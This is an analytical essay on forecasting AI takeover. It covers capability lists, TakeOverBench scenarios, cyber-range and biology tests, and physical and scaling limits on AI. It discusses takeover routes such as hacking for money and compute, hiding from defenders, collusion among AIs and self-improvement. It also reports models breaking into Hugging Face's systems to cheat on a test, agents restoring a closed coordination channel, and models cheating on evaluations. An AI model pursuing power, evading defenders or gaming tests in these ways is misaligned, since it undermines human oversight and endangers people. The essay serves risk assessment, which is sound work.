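| Strategy | Strategising | Political strategy, long-horizon planning | Business, military and political strategy, agentic planning |
| Influencing people | Social manipulation | Persuasion and manipulation, deception | Persuasion and manipulation |
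| Breaking into computers | Hacking | Cyber-offence | Hacking |
| Weapons and technology | Technology research | Weapons acquisition | Research and engineering |
| Earning money | Economic productivity | Part of self-proliferation | Part of business strategy |
| Escaping and running copies | Part of hacking | Self-proliferation | Not listed separately |
| Understanding its position | Not listed separately | Situational awareness | Strategic awareness |

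Situational awareness and strategic awareness are different abilities. An AI with situational awareness knows that it is an AI, which company trained it and whether it is being tested. It could know all this and still be naive about politics. To take over, it would need situational awareness to behave well during tests and strategic awareness to choose a route to power.

Carlsmith deliberately set a low standard, so some AIs that meet it might not be threatening even in large numbers. He had not heard of a capability threshold that was both necessary and sufficient for danger, and he doubted that one exists.

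The lists also imply different rules for combining abilities. Carlsmith considers planning and strategic awareness always necessary, but thinks different sets of other skills could provide the power. Bostrom thought an AI with a few narrow skills could use them to develop others. For example, one skilled at AI research might build its own social skills. Shevlane and colleagues expect the riskiest cases to combine several capabilities and call for research on which combinations are worst. They add that an AI may not need every capability itself, because its user, hired workers or other AIs can sometimes supply what it lacks.

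### TakeOverBench's four scenarios

TakeOverBench is a website that tracks progress towards an AI takeover. The Existential Risk Observatory and PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in training the most powerful AI, launched it in January 2026. They tried to identify which combinations of capabilities matter by matching the nine from Shevlane and colleagues to four takeover scenarios.

Takeover using weapons of mass destruction requires seven capabilities, including situational awareness, long-horizon planning, cyber-offence and self-proliferation. Takeover by persuasion requires six, including the same four. If AIs that already hold powerful positions collude, they need only long-horizon planning, situational awareness and political strategy. They don't need hacking or weapons skills because people have already given them access, so this scenario depends heavily on how much control people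 hand over. The fourth scenario, in which an AI rapidly improves itself, requires only skill at AI development.

TakeOverBench's *AI takes over by self-improving* says this kind of takeover becomes possible once AIs have the capabilities it lists. The site makes the same claim about its other scenarios. This is a strong claim, because no one has shown that the lists are complete. RAND, for example, thought an AI that killed everyone would also have to keep running without human maintainers, and none of TakeOverBench's nine capabilities clearly covers that.

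TakeOverBench's *Benchmarks* assigns a public test to every capability except deception. In a version from about April 2026, the best scores ranged from 85% for situational awareness to 12% for long-horizon planning, with 61% for AI development, 55% for cyber-offence and 23% for political strategy.

These percentages come from unrelated tests, so a higher score in one ability than in another doesn't mean AI is closer to the level a takeover needs. The planning figure comes from METR's time horizon, which has no natural maximum, so someone has to decide what length counts as 100%. For political strategy, the site uses a forecasting test, but an AI could predict elections well without being able to build a coalition. The persuasion score comes from a game in which a model tries to get its partner to say a secret word.

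The site also projects each trend forward, using an S-shaped curve for tests with a maximum score. Such a curve can estimate when a test will become too easy to be useful, but, as with the Epoch Capabilities Index, nobody knows what score a takeover would require. The scores are more useful for tracking one ability over time and for showing where evidence is missing. In that version, the persuasion and self-proliferation results were already 13 months old and came from models that their developers had since replaced.

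Developers may also train their models to do well on the tests. When a reader raised this under *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*, one of the site's creators replied that companies have little reason to optimise for many of the tests, such as those on biological weapons, because they have little commercial value. He accepted that companies mostly do already optimise for tests of valuable skills, such as those METR measures. If so, the scores for software skills may rise faster than the skills themselves.

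### Whether the weakest or the strongest ability decides

Within each TakeOverBench scenario, an AI needs every ability on the list. This can be written as a condition. Let aᵢ be the AI's level in ability i, and rᵢ the level that a takeover requires. If every ability is needed, a takeover becomes possible when

min(aᵢ / rᵢ) ≥ 1,

so the weakest ability, relative to what is required, sets the date. If one very strong ability can buy all the others, the condition is

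max(aᵢ / rᵢ) ≥ 1,

and the strongest ability sets the date.

The difference can be large. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a takeover involves four abilities, and the required level in each is 120 on a scale where the best human experts score 100.

| Ability | Score now | Gain per year | Years until 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 130 | 40 | 0 |
| AI research | 80 | 20 | 2 |
| Persuasion | 100 | 5 | 4 |
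| Long-term strategy | 50 | 10 | 7 |

If a takeover requires all four abilities, the AI will not pass for another seven years, when its strategy has improved enough, and faster progress in hacking will not change that. If the AI can use one ability to acquire the rest, its hacking is already good enough to pass. Its average score is 90 in both cases, so an index that averaged the abilities would not show which test it had passed.

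An AI's weaknesses would probably matter, because people resisting a takeover would look for whatever the AI did badly. If it hid poorly, they would search for it, and if it could not hold an alliance together, they would try to split its allies. Bostrom believed that a patient, well-coordinated agent that was strong in only a few narrow areas could eventually take over much of the accessible universe. But he was describing an agent with no opponents, which would have time to correct its weaknesses.

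A commenter on *Superintelligence 8* argued the opposite. An AI superb at manipulating people could persuade AI researchers to improve it. One superb at hacking or business could get a lot of money, and might then hire the researchers even if its social skills were only human. An AI good at inventing technology could sell its inventions.

Such purchases work only while other people allow them. Another commenter in the reading group imagined an AI that traded shares so well that it gained a large part of the world's wealth. Someone replied that governments would close the stock markets, or make traders sign paper contracts in person, before they let one trader become that dominant. The AI would need good timing and some ability to hide its intentions to turn its money into something harder to take away before governments reacted.

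Buying an ability also takes skill. An AI that hires a political strategist has to recognise a good one, judge the advice and keep the strategist from working out what the advice is for. The most plausible rule therefore lies between the two extremes and requires one outstanding ability and at least moderate competence in the rest. If "moderate" means 60 in the example, the AI passes after one year, when its strategy score rises from 50 to 60. Depending on the rule, a forecast can thus range from today to seven years away, even if forecasters agree on how capable the AI is and how fast it is improving.

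In TakeOverBench, each takeover scenario requires all of its listed abilities, but any one scenario is enough. One scenario requires only skill at AI development, so the benchmark's earliest takeover date can't be later than the date when an AI has enough of that skill. If that scenario is wrong, and an AI also needs social and strategic skills that it can't develop for itself, a takeover could come much later.

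### AI research as a special case

AI research might produce abilities that nobody has yet, which money can't buy. An AI that was better than people at training AI could find its own weaknesses and train itself, or a successor, to overcome them. In the example, AI research reaches 120 after two years, when persuasion is at 110 and strategy is at 70. If the AI could then improve three times as fast at everything, its strategy would reach 120 in another year and eight months, and it would have all four abilities in under four years instead of seven.

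The best public evidence that AI already speeds up AI research is METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

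People still direct the work, although The Indian Express reports that METR saw signs that AI would soon contribute more by itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had in mid-July were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

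Much of this evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. A developer can check a program or a proof within minutes and reward the model for getting it right. If AI research mainly speeds up progress on tasks like these, an AI that is good at hacking but poor at politics will get better at hacking, but not necessarily at politics.

A stronger version of this doubt is that social and strategic skill can't be learned without contact with people. Carlsmith notes that a single human with no education or help would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, because human ability depends so much on what people learn from one another. Otto Barten, one of TakeOverBench's creators, makes the related objection that intelligence needs society to become powerful, and that society will help only an intelligence that shares its aims. He considers this less relevant when some people cooperate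 with the AI, for example in a takeover that begins inside a government or an AI laboratory.

AI models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and chatbots talk to people all the time, so they are not isolated in the way an uneducated human would be. These conversations provide plenty of feedback on what persuades people in a single conversation. A five-year political plan, however, provides only one result, after five years. Many copies of a model could try different plans at once, but they would be acting in the same world, so one copy's failure might put people on guard against the others.

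An AI could practise on simulated people instead. This would work well if AI research produced accurate models of how voters, generals and rivals react, but the developers would need real events to check them. If strategy in the example can improve only through real experience, it keeps gaining 10 points a year however good the AI becomes at research, and the wait is still seven years. So people who expect self-improvement to lead quickly to takeover must also assume that an AI can learn strategy mostly from existing records and simulations.

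### Simulated network attacks

Hacking is one of the best-tested abilities on the lists and the one with the clearest recent gains. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges and has models attack them without human help. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a range named The Last Ones, where an attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to do this. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

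By May a newer version of the same model had finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. That version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. Both networks were small and undefended, and the models started with access to them. AISI also uses a set of shorter hacking tasks. In February it estimated that the length of the tasks that models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview then completed the six longest tasks every time, so the set was no longer hard enough to measure it well.

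AISI responded with a harder range, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. It published the results on December 1 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The range took five months to design, build and secure, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Vishal Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

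The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection software, but no person or AI responded to the intrusion, and there were no real users. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they had no login details. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team.

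AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", and larger budgets or better tools might improve them. However, the error in the starting position biases the results upward. Repeated success on one network is also weak evidence of success on others. Even for this network, 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate of about 78%. AISI had found in July that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a high score can partly reflect flaws in a test.

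Models have more room to improve on a different set of challenges, which is based on real systems. Irregular, a company that tests models' offensive security skills, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%), up from 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

For a takeover, the lack of defenders in the tests matters more than the points the models missed. An AI that used hacking to acquire its other abilities would have to steal money or computing power and keep it for months while skilled people looked for the thief. The ranges tested whether models could break in but not whether they could stay hidden afterwards, which is probably harder against an organisation that knows it is under attack.

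None of the three lists treats cooperation between AIs as a separate ability, but the incident at Hugging Face, an AI company, provides some evidence about it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on a test. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from CSIS, a Washington research institute, describes how agents restored a channel for coordinating with one another within days of OpenAI closing it. This shows that agents can work together towards a shared short-term aim without being told to, but not that they would stay united through a long struggle for power.

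### Work in a biology laboratory

AI's written knowledge of biology is far ahead of its demonstrated effect on laboratory work. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts tried to write a feasible procedure for recovering a virus. The odds of success were 4.7 times as high for those who used a frontier model as for those who had only the internet. If one in five had succeeded without AI, for example, just over half would have succeeded with it.

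Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work in a randomised trial published in February 2026. The 153 participants had to carry out several stages of the work, and some had help from mid-2025 models. CSIS reports that AI had no significant effect on whether participants completed the stages.

The trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. If it had two equal groups and 10% of the people without AI succeeded, AI would have had to raise success to about 28% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a very large benefit from the models tested than against a smaller but useful one. Those models are also more than a year old, and no comparable trial of 2026 models has appeared.

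The trial matters for takeover because an AI without capable robots needs people to do its physical work. If its instructions can't turn a novice into a competent technician, it has to recruit trained staff, who are fewer and more likely to understand what they are making. But an AI that directed the work, watching through cameras and correcting mistakes, might help a novice do more than one that only answered questions.

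Experts with a laboratory can already gain more from AI. In research that CSIS describes, scientists used AI models trained on genetic sequences to design thousands of viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. The project needed specially adapted models, DNA synthesis and extensive screening by expert researchers, so the AI supplied only part of what was necessary.

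CSIS compares this to a ladder on which a state or a well-equipped laboratory already has most of the rungs, while a novice has very few. AI can add the same rung for both but bring only the state or laboratory within reach of a harmful result. Similarly, the biology skills of an AI seeking control become much more dangerous once it has influence over an organisation with equipment and staff. CSIS suggests that AI's hacking ability advanced sooner because hacking is done entirely on computers and developers can easily check whether an attempt succeeded.

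### Planning over months and years

Long-term planning in open-ended settings is the ability with the least direct evidence. Shevlane and colleagues require that a model be able to adapt its plans to unexpected obstacles and adversaries, and to plan effectively in unfamiliar settings without much trial and error. Zero Energy provides evidence for part of this. The models formed hypotheses about unfamiliar systems, designed experiments and built their own tools over many hours. But they had one fixed goal and no opponent who learned from their attempts. They could also experiment freely, while an AI trying to gain power over people would have few chances to do so.

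METR's time horizon has similar gaps, as Witkin pointed out. None of TakeOverBench's tests follows a single plan for months while people react to it. Anthropic's research is more open-ended, but people still direct it. Politics is further from what the tests measure. CSIS points out that AI can produce propaganda in huge quantities, but that political influence also requires an audience and access to the platforms that reach it.

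This gap matters whichever rule is right. If a takeover needs every ability, poor planning could delay it for years after AI surpasses the best human hackers. If an AI can use one strong ability to get the others, it still has to plan what to get, in what order and from whom. A human accomplice could do the planning, but might then use the AI to take power for themselves, as in the coups that Forethought describes.

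The gap will also be hard to close by testing. A direct test of a two-year plan takes two years, and developers replace their models much sooner. Evaluators can run shorter exercises with human opponents and extend them as models improve, but they will have to judge from plans lasting weeks whether a model could carry out one lasting years.

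## How far physical and algorithmic limits lie above present AI

If today's AI is too poor at planning or persuasion to take over, a later model might be good enough, unless AI reaches a limit first. The lowest limit one might expect is the level of the best humans, because nobody has seen a more capable mind. The limits set by physics are much higher.

### Why humans are unlikely to mark the limit

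The human brain evolved to fit an animal's body as well as to think. It runs on 10 to 20 watts and must fit in a skull small enough for birth. Nerve signals travel at most about 100 metres a second, roughly three million times slower than light. Takahashi attributes the brain's response time of around a tenth of a second to this speed and to the brain's size. The brain also gets little training, since a person of 30 has lived for only about a billion seconds.

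A data centre can be far larger than a brain, use far more power and train on far more material. With today's chips, a one-gigawatt data centre can perform about 10²² operations a second. Takahashi puts the brain at 10¹⁶ operations a second, and Cotra's central estimate was 10¹⁵, so the data centre does as much raw computation as one to ten million brains. Raw computation is therefore not limited to the scale of one brain, though whether the data centre can do the thinking of a million people depends on its software.

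Brains are also limited in how they learn. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* points out that a synapse, the connection between two nerve cells, changes only in response to what happens near it, whereas the usual method of training AI adjusts all of a network's connections together. An artificial network can also reuse the same learned values in many places, which a brain cannot. People have to share what they know through language, while copies of an AI might pass their internal states to one another directly. Evolution also often leaves poor designs in place, such as the giraffe's nerve that runs down the neck and back up, ending close to where it began.

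Google DeepMind assumes in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that there is "no human ceiling", meaning that AI will not stop improving at a task once it matches the most capable person. It gives three reasons. First, machines already far exceed people at some tasks. By 2024 the best chess program had an Elo rating of 3643, against a human record of 2882, which gives it an expected win rate of 98.8% against the strongest player in history. AlphaFold predicts protein shapes better than any scientist. Second, AI systems are becoming more general, so Google DeepMind expects such results in more and more tasks. Third, it looked for a principled argument that AI would stop at human level and found none.

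The chess result is weaker evidence than the rating gap suggests, because chess has fixed rules and a program can play itself millions of times. Google DeepMind's example of a more general system was OpenAI's o1, which it described only as approaching the performance of human experts. Better examples have appeared since. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on progress beyond human-level AI, lists a claimed proof about the equations of fluid flow and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. These still come from fields where a computer can check much of the work.

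Google DeepMind found no counterargument, but it calls its search "somewhat anecdotal". One possible counterargument is that models learn from human writing and so can't get much better than the people who wrote it. Go is evidence against this as a general rule. The first program to beat the best players had studied human games, but later versions surpassed it by playing only against themselves. Real politics offers far less practice than Go does, so AI might stay near human level there. But that limit would apply to only one ability, and a better source of practice could remove it.

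In 2017, the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from technology, published the 23 Asilomar AI Principles. One of them says that, since there is no consensus, people should "avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". For *How Smart Can AI Get?*, Conn (2017) interviewed researchers about this principle and found that they generally agreed with it, though for different reasons. Roman Yampolskiy compared it to cryptography, where designers prepare for the worst case. Dan Weld agreed with the wording but feared that it implied superhuman AI was close, which would distract people from job losses and from terrorists who use AI.

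Conn explains the principle as a reason to assume, for safety, that AI capabilities have no upper limits. This goes further than the principle's wording, which equally discourages confidence that AI can improve forever. The principle is useful for planning, but it contains no evidence about where the limits are, and forecasting a takeover requires some estimate of them.

### Forethought's estimate

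Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) is a rough research note that tries to measure how far present AI is from those limits. It measures this in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gain from better software. Open Philanthropy gives the example that one operation with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. The note leaves out regulation and other human constraints, and Forethought accepts that progress could slow long before AI gets near a physical limit.

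Forethought estimates how far AI software could improve by comparing AI training with human learning. A brain performing 10¹⁵ operations a second performs about 10²⁴ in 30 years. Forethought assumes that training GPT-6, a future model as far beyond GPT-4 as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2, will take 10²⁹. If each of those operations is as useful as one in the brain, GPT-6 needs 100,000 times as much computation as a person to learn. Software could therefore improve by at least five orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Forethought adds another four to ten for possible improvements on human learning, which gives a total of 9 to 15, and uses the midpoint, 12.

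The estimate for chip technology has a firmer basis in physics. Erasing one bit of information releases at least k_B T ln 2 of energy, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. This minimum is called Landauer's limit. At room temperature it is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. An operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one loses 8 bits, and intermediate steps lose a few more, so Forethought allows 10 erasures per operation:

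3 × 10²⁰ / 10 = 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule.

Today's chips reach about 10¹³. The limit is three million times higher, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude, which the note rounds to 6. Takahashi's more realistic formula for the number of erasures in an operation on N-bit numbers is N log N. For 10-bit numbers, that is about 33 erasures (using log base 2), which would reduce the gap to almost exactly 6 orders of magnitude.

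Current chip designs can reach only about two of these orders of magnitude, since Epoch AI estimates that they could improve 200-fold. The rest require technology that nobody has developed. However, Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. Reversible computing would avoid such operations and could in principle go below this limit, but Takahashi considers it uncertain when such machines will be available.

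Some critics think practical limits are much closer, because they believe the brain is already near them. Yudkowsky estimates that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit allows. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* argues that synapses multiply and add analogue signals, which takes a minimum energy orders of magnitude higher. An estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second on 20 watts gives the brain 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule, and Takahashi's figures give it 10¹⁵. If no machine could do better than the brain, chips could become only about 5 to 100 times more efficient. But the 200-fold improvement Epoch considers possible would take them past both figures.

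Even if the critics are right about energy, a machine can still be bigger than a brain. An efficiency limit sets the minimum electricity needed for a given amount of thinking, and operators can buy more. The critics reply that adding chips takes time and money, and that doubling the hardware in a data centre less than doubles its useful output.

Forethought's third source of growth is making more chips. AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity when Forethought wrote the note, so it supposes that their share could grow 100-fold. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy the economy captures about 3,000-fold. Together these give a 300,000-fold increase, or about five orders of magnitude. Capturing all the sun's output from space would add nine more.

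The 3,000-fold increase would raise human energy use from about 20 terawatts to about 60,000, which is well over half of the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface. Capturing that much would require covering much of the oceans and giving up most farming. The figure is useful as a physical limit, but people would surely object long before industry reached it.

Better software alone gives 12 orders of magnitude. The total rises to 18 if chip technology also reaches its limit, 23 if chip production grows as far as energy on Earth allows, and 32 if production can use the sun's entire output. One reader pointed out that some of these figures are much more reliable than others. Astronomers know the sun's output well, whereas the software estimate is mostly guesswork. The software estimate also matters most for a sudden takeover, because developers can change software much faster than they can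 build factories.

### The starting point of the software figure

The GPT-6 in the note was a guess about a future model. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but almost certainly trained it with much less than 10²⁹ operations. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about ten models would pass 10²⁶ operations by 2026, a thousandth of Forethought's 10²⁹. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, the $140 billion training systems planned for 2028 would each allow a run of about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, if built. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* forecasts enough chips by 2030 for a run of between 10²⁹ and 5 × 10³⁰ operations.

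As of September 2025, the largest published estimate for an actual model was 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, for Grok 4. If the biggest runs keep growing about fourfold a year, as they have for over a decade, they will reach 10²⁹ around 2029. The note's baseline for software improvements is therefore a model from about 2029, while its baseline for chip improvements is 2025 hardware.

Starting from Grok 4 instead, the gap between AI and human learning is

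log₁₀(5 × 10²⁶ / 10²⁴) ≈ 2.7

orders of magnitude instead of 5. With the same four to ten added, the range becomes 6.7 to 12.7, and the midpoint 9.7. The newer guess of 1.3 × 10²⁷ for a frontier model of 2026 changes this little, giving a gap of 3.1 and a midpoint of 10.1.

| What improves | Forethought's total | Total starting from Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Software only | 12 | about 10 |
| Software and chip technology | 18 | about 16 |
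| Both, with chip production using energy on Earth | 23 | about 21 |
| Both, with chip production using all solar energy | 32 | about 30 |

Even the lower totals are enormous. Software has recently become about three times as efficient each year, and at that pace an improvement of ten orders of magnitude would take about 21 years.

The correction may also be too large. The size of a training run shows how inefficiently an AI learns only if the AI ends up as capable as a person. Grok 4 is well below top-expert level, so today's software would need a larger run to reach that level. In its longer paper, Forethought uses a figure of 10²⁸ operations for an AI that could do all AI research by itself. If today's software needed that many to reach top-expert level, the gap to human learning would be four orders of magnitude, even if no one had yet done a run that large. Allowing for uncertainty,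 the paper puts the gap at two to six orders, and the whole distance to the limits of software at 6 to 16. The reworked estimate of 6.7 to 12.7 orders is near the middle of that range, so the choice of starting point matters less than the uncertainty about everything else.

### How much better than a brain software could learn

Most of the software estimate comes from the four to ten orders above human learning. Forethought multiplies seven possible improvements:

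| Improvement on human learning | Estimated gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Much more data for the size of the network | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Studying only relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
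| Better communication than language allows | 3 to 10 times |

The first row has by far the widest range. A common rule for language models is to train on about 20 tokens for each connection in the network. The brain has around 10¹⁴ synapses, but Forethought counts only one piece of data per second of life, or 10⁹ by the age of 30. By the same rule, the brain should have two million times as much data. A smaller network trained on more data could therefore match the brain using 10,000 to 100,000 times less computation.

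This comparison is doubtful because, as Forethought acknowledges, the best balance for a brain may be completely different. A second of sight and hearing also contains much more information than one token of text, so the brain may be less short of data than the calculation suggests. If this factor were only 10, the upper end of the table's range would fall by four orders of magnitude.

Forethought first published the combined range for all seven factors as 4 to 12 orders of magnitude, but a reader added them up and found that the upper end should be 14. Forethought corrected the sum but kept 10 as its upper limit, because some of the improvements may overlap and 14 seemed extremely high. The reader found 14 less surprising, noting that the cost of a transistor fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. Forethought replied that transistors started far below anything evolution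 had produced, whereas these gains would start from the level of the brain.

Forethought doubted the high figures because Epoch had never found a gain in training efficiency much larger than two orders of magnitude. The same reader noticed that Epoch measured how much less computation a model needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Such savings have an obvious limit, since no software could train an expert on a pocket calculator. Forethought's estimate concerns how much more capable a model could become with the same computation, and one of its authors knew of no data on that. The historical record is therefore weak evidence against the high figures, but those figures came from asking people to guess.

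*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) also has AI progress eventually flatten, at "the limits of intelligence". The model comes from the forecasters who wrote AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress. In the model, these limits slow progress somewhat but usually make little difference to how soon AI reaches superintelligence, defined there as AI whose lead over the best humans, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. The limits must therefore usually lie well above that level. In some simulations, rapid improvement ends before AI reaches superintelligence, but the cause is a lack of computing power.

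*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also cites two more distant physical limits. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that computing power cannot keep doubling every 18 months beyond 2250, even in the best laptop that physics allows. Another calculation, based on the expansion of the universe, puts the limit about 600 years away. Google DeepMind considers both too remote to affect when AI will match the top 1% of skilled adults at most non-physical work.

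### From effective compute to capability

All these estimates share a more basic weakness. They are estimates of an input, effective compute, but a takeover depends on what an AI can do, and there is no agreed rule for converting one into the other. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year through cheaper hardware (1.5 times), more spending (2.5 times) and better algorithms (3 times). They say it is hard to predict how much capability this growth will produce, and they describe two possibilities. If each equal gain in capability requires ten times as much effective compute as the last, exponential growth in compute brings only steady progress. If capability is proportional to effective compute, it grows exponentially too. They think either could happen, or anything in between.

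Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to past training runs, have predicted fairly well how models improve with more computation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites work by Kaplan and colleagues that found these trends held across six orders of magnitude, but the laws sometimes break down. Forethought's longer paper assumes that each doubling of effective compute will keep helping as much as it has so far. It also represents capability as a single number for skill at AI research, so its ten or twelve orders of magnitude of room for improvement don't measure how much better AI could get at persuasion or political strategy.

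Even for existing models, it is uncertain how much capability scores rise with effective compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year while the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by 14 points, each order of magnitude corresponds to about 14 points. By another estimate, GPT-5 had 10,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4. It scored 28 points higher, so each order of magnitude would correspond to only 7 points. Ten more orders of magnitude could therefore add 140 points or 70, if the relationship holds far beyond anything tested.

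Expressing such a gain in IQ points does not make it easier to understand. In a footnote, Forethought roughly equates doubling the computation a person uses to learn over a lifetime with a gain of 30 IQ points. Ten orders of magnitude are about 33 doublings, which by this rule would add about 1,000 points. Such a score would have no meaning, because IQ measures how a person ranks among other people.

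## Whether building more capable AI becomes too hard to continue

The laws of physics allow AI to become much more capable, but developers may never achieve most of that improvement. Computing power could become too expensive, useful training data could run out, or new ideas could become too hard to find. Each of these would be a soft limit, meaning that more money or a better method might raise it.

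### The cost of scaling

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. Scaling laws describe how the loss falls as developers use more computation for training. They usually take the form of a power law:

L(C) = L∞ + k × C^(−α)

C is the amount of computation, and L∞ is the loss that no amount of computation can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term, k × C^(−α), is the error that more computation can reduce. Researchers choose k and α to fit past training runs.

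Suppose that α is 0.15, a realistic value for language models, and that a developer starts from Grok 4's training run of about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Removing the reducible error a quarter at a time would take the following runs:

| Reducible error left | Computation needed (FLOP) | Multiple of the previous run |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 × 10²⁶ | – |
| 75% | 3 × 10²⁷ | 7 |
| 50% | 5 × 10²⁸ | 15 |
| 25% | 5 × 10³⁰ | 100 |

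Each step brings the same gain, but the multiple rises from 7 to 100, and no finite run removes the last quarter.

The run that halves the error is about the largest that each of the $140 billion systems planned for 2028 could handle. The next run would cost $14 trillion at the same prices, or about $1.8 trillion if the developer waited five years while chips became 1.5 times cheaper each year. If today's chips did useful work 40% of the time, a 100-day run of that size would draw about 150 gigawatts, nearly a third of average American electricity use. It is also at the top of the range that Epoch AI expects chip supplies to allow by 2030. On these assumptions, developers could probably afford the first two steps within a few years, but the third would strain the resources of the richest countries.

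CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found similarly poor returns in an early study of AI-written computer programs. Raising a model's computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of programs that passed their tests from about 65% to 75%. A billion dollars would apparently have brought it to only 80%, and a trillion to 90%. But record pass rates were already higher than that because users had found better ways to apply existing models, so the projection, though correct for one method, badly underestimated what AI could do.

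A falling loss is also hard to translate into ability. Using Epoch's data, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give an estimate that works out at about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each tenfold increase in training computation. That gain has looked nearly constant across many orders of magnitude, so the index keeps rising steadily as long as developers keep multiplying the computation.

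Training computation has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, which would add 9 or 10 points a year. Algorithms that become three times as efficient each year would add another 7. The total of 16 or 17 is a little higher than the 14 points a year that Epoch measured, which is reasonable agreement for such uncertain inputs. By this rough estimate, if developers could no longer afford larger training runs, growth would fall by more than half, to about 7 points a year.

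Even those 7 points might not last, because better algorithms may need more computation to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster for large training runs than for small ones. They illustrate an extreme case with the formula

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training computation. If T is 100 and A is 20, capability is 2,000. Better algorithms can raise it to 10,000, but once A reaches 100, further improvements add nothing until T grows too. A less worrying explanation is that researchers developed algorithms for large runs because they expected ever larger runs. If computation stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of a fixed amount.

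Politics may also limit spending and hardware. Local opposition led companies to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and cancellations over three years came to $85 billion. That total is still less than the price of one training system of the kind planned for 2028.

The cost of scaling has already led developers to make smaller models than they could, but it hasn't stopped progress. In *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, a 2026 debate with Dwarkesh Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ryan Greenblatt recalls that GPT-4 cost roughly $30 per million output tokens, while Anthropic's far more capable Mythos costs about $50. Prices would probably have risen much more if models had grown as fast as computing budgets. He thinks developers prefer smaller models partly because they can train more of them and learn from each one,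 and partly because some very large runs, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.5, were disappointing.

### Running out of human examples

Models learn largely from what people have written, which could hold them near human level however much computation they use. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a forum post from about 2023, compares an AI to a brilliant person raised in a rainforest, who would learn a great deal about plants but would not suddenly discover quantum physics. The post puts the likely upper limit at a very intelligent human who remembers everything humanity knows. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, from about the same time, adds that AIs that match elite experts will by definition have outgrown the examples experts can write.

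One commenter on the rainforest post replied that people learn far more than AI does from far less text, so better algorithms must be possible. This is a good answer to the claim that text will run out, but a weaker one to the claim that text contains only what people already know.

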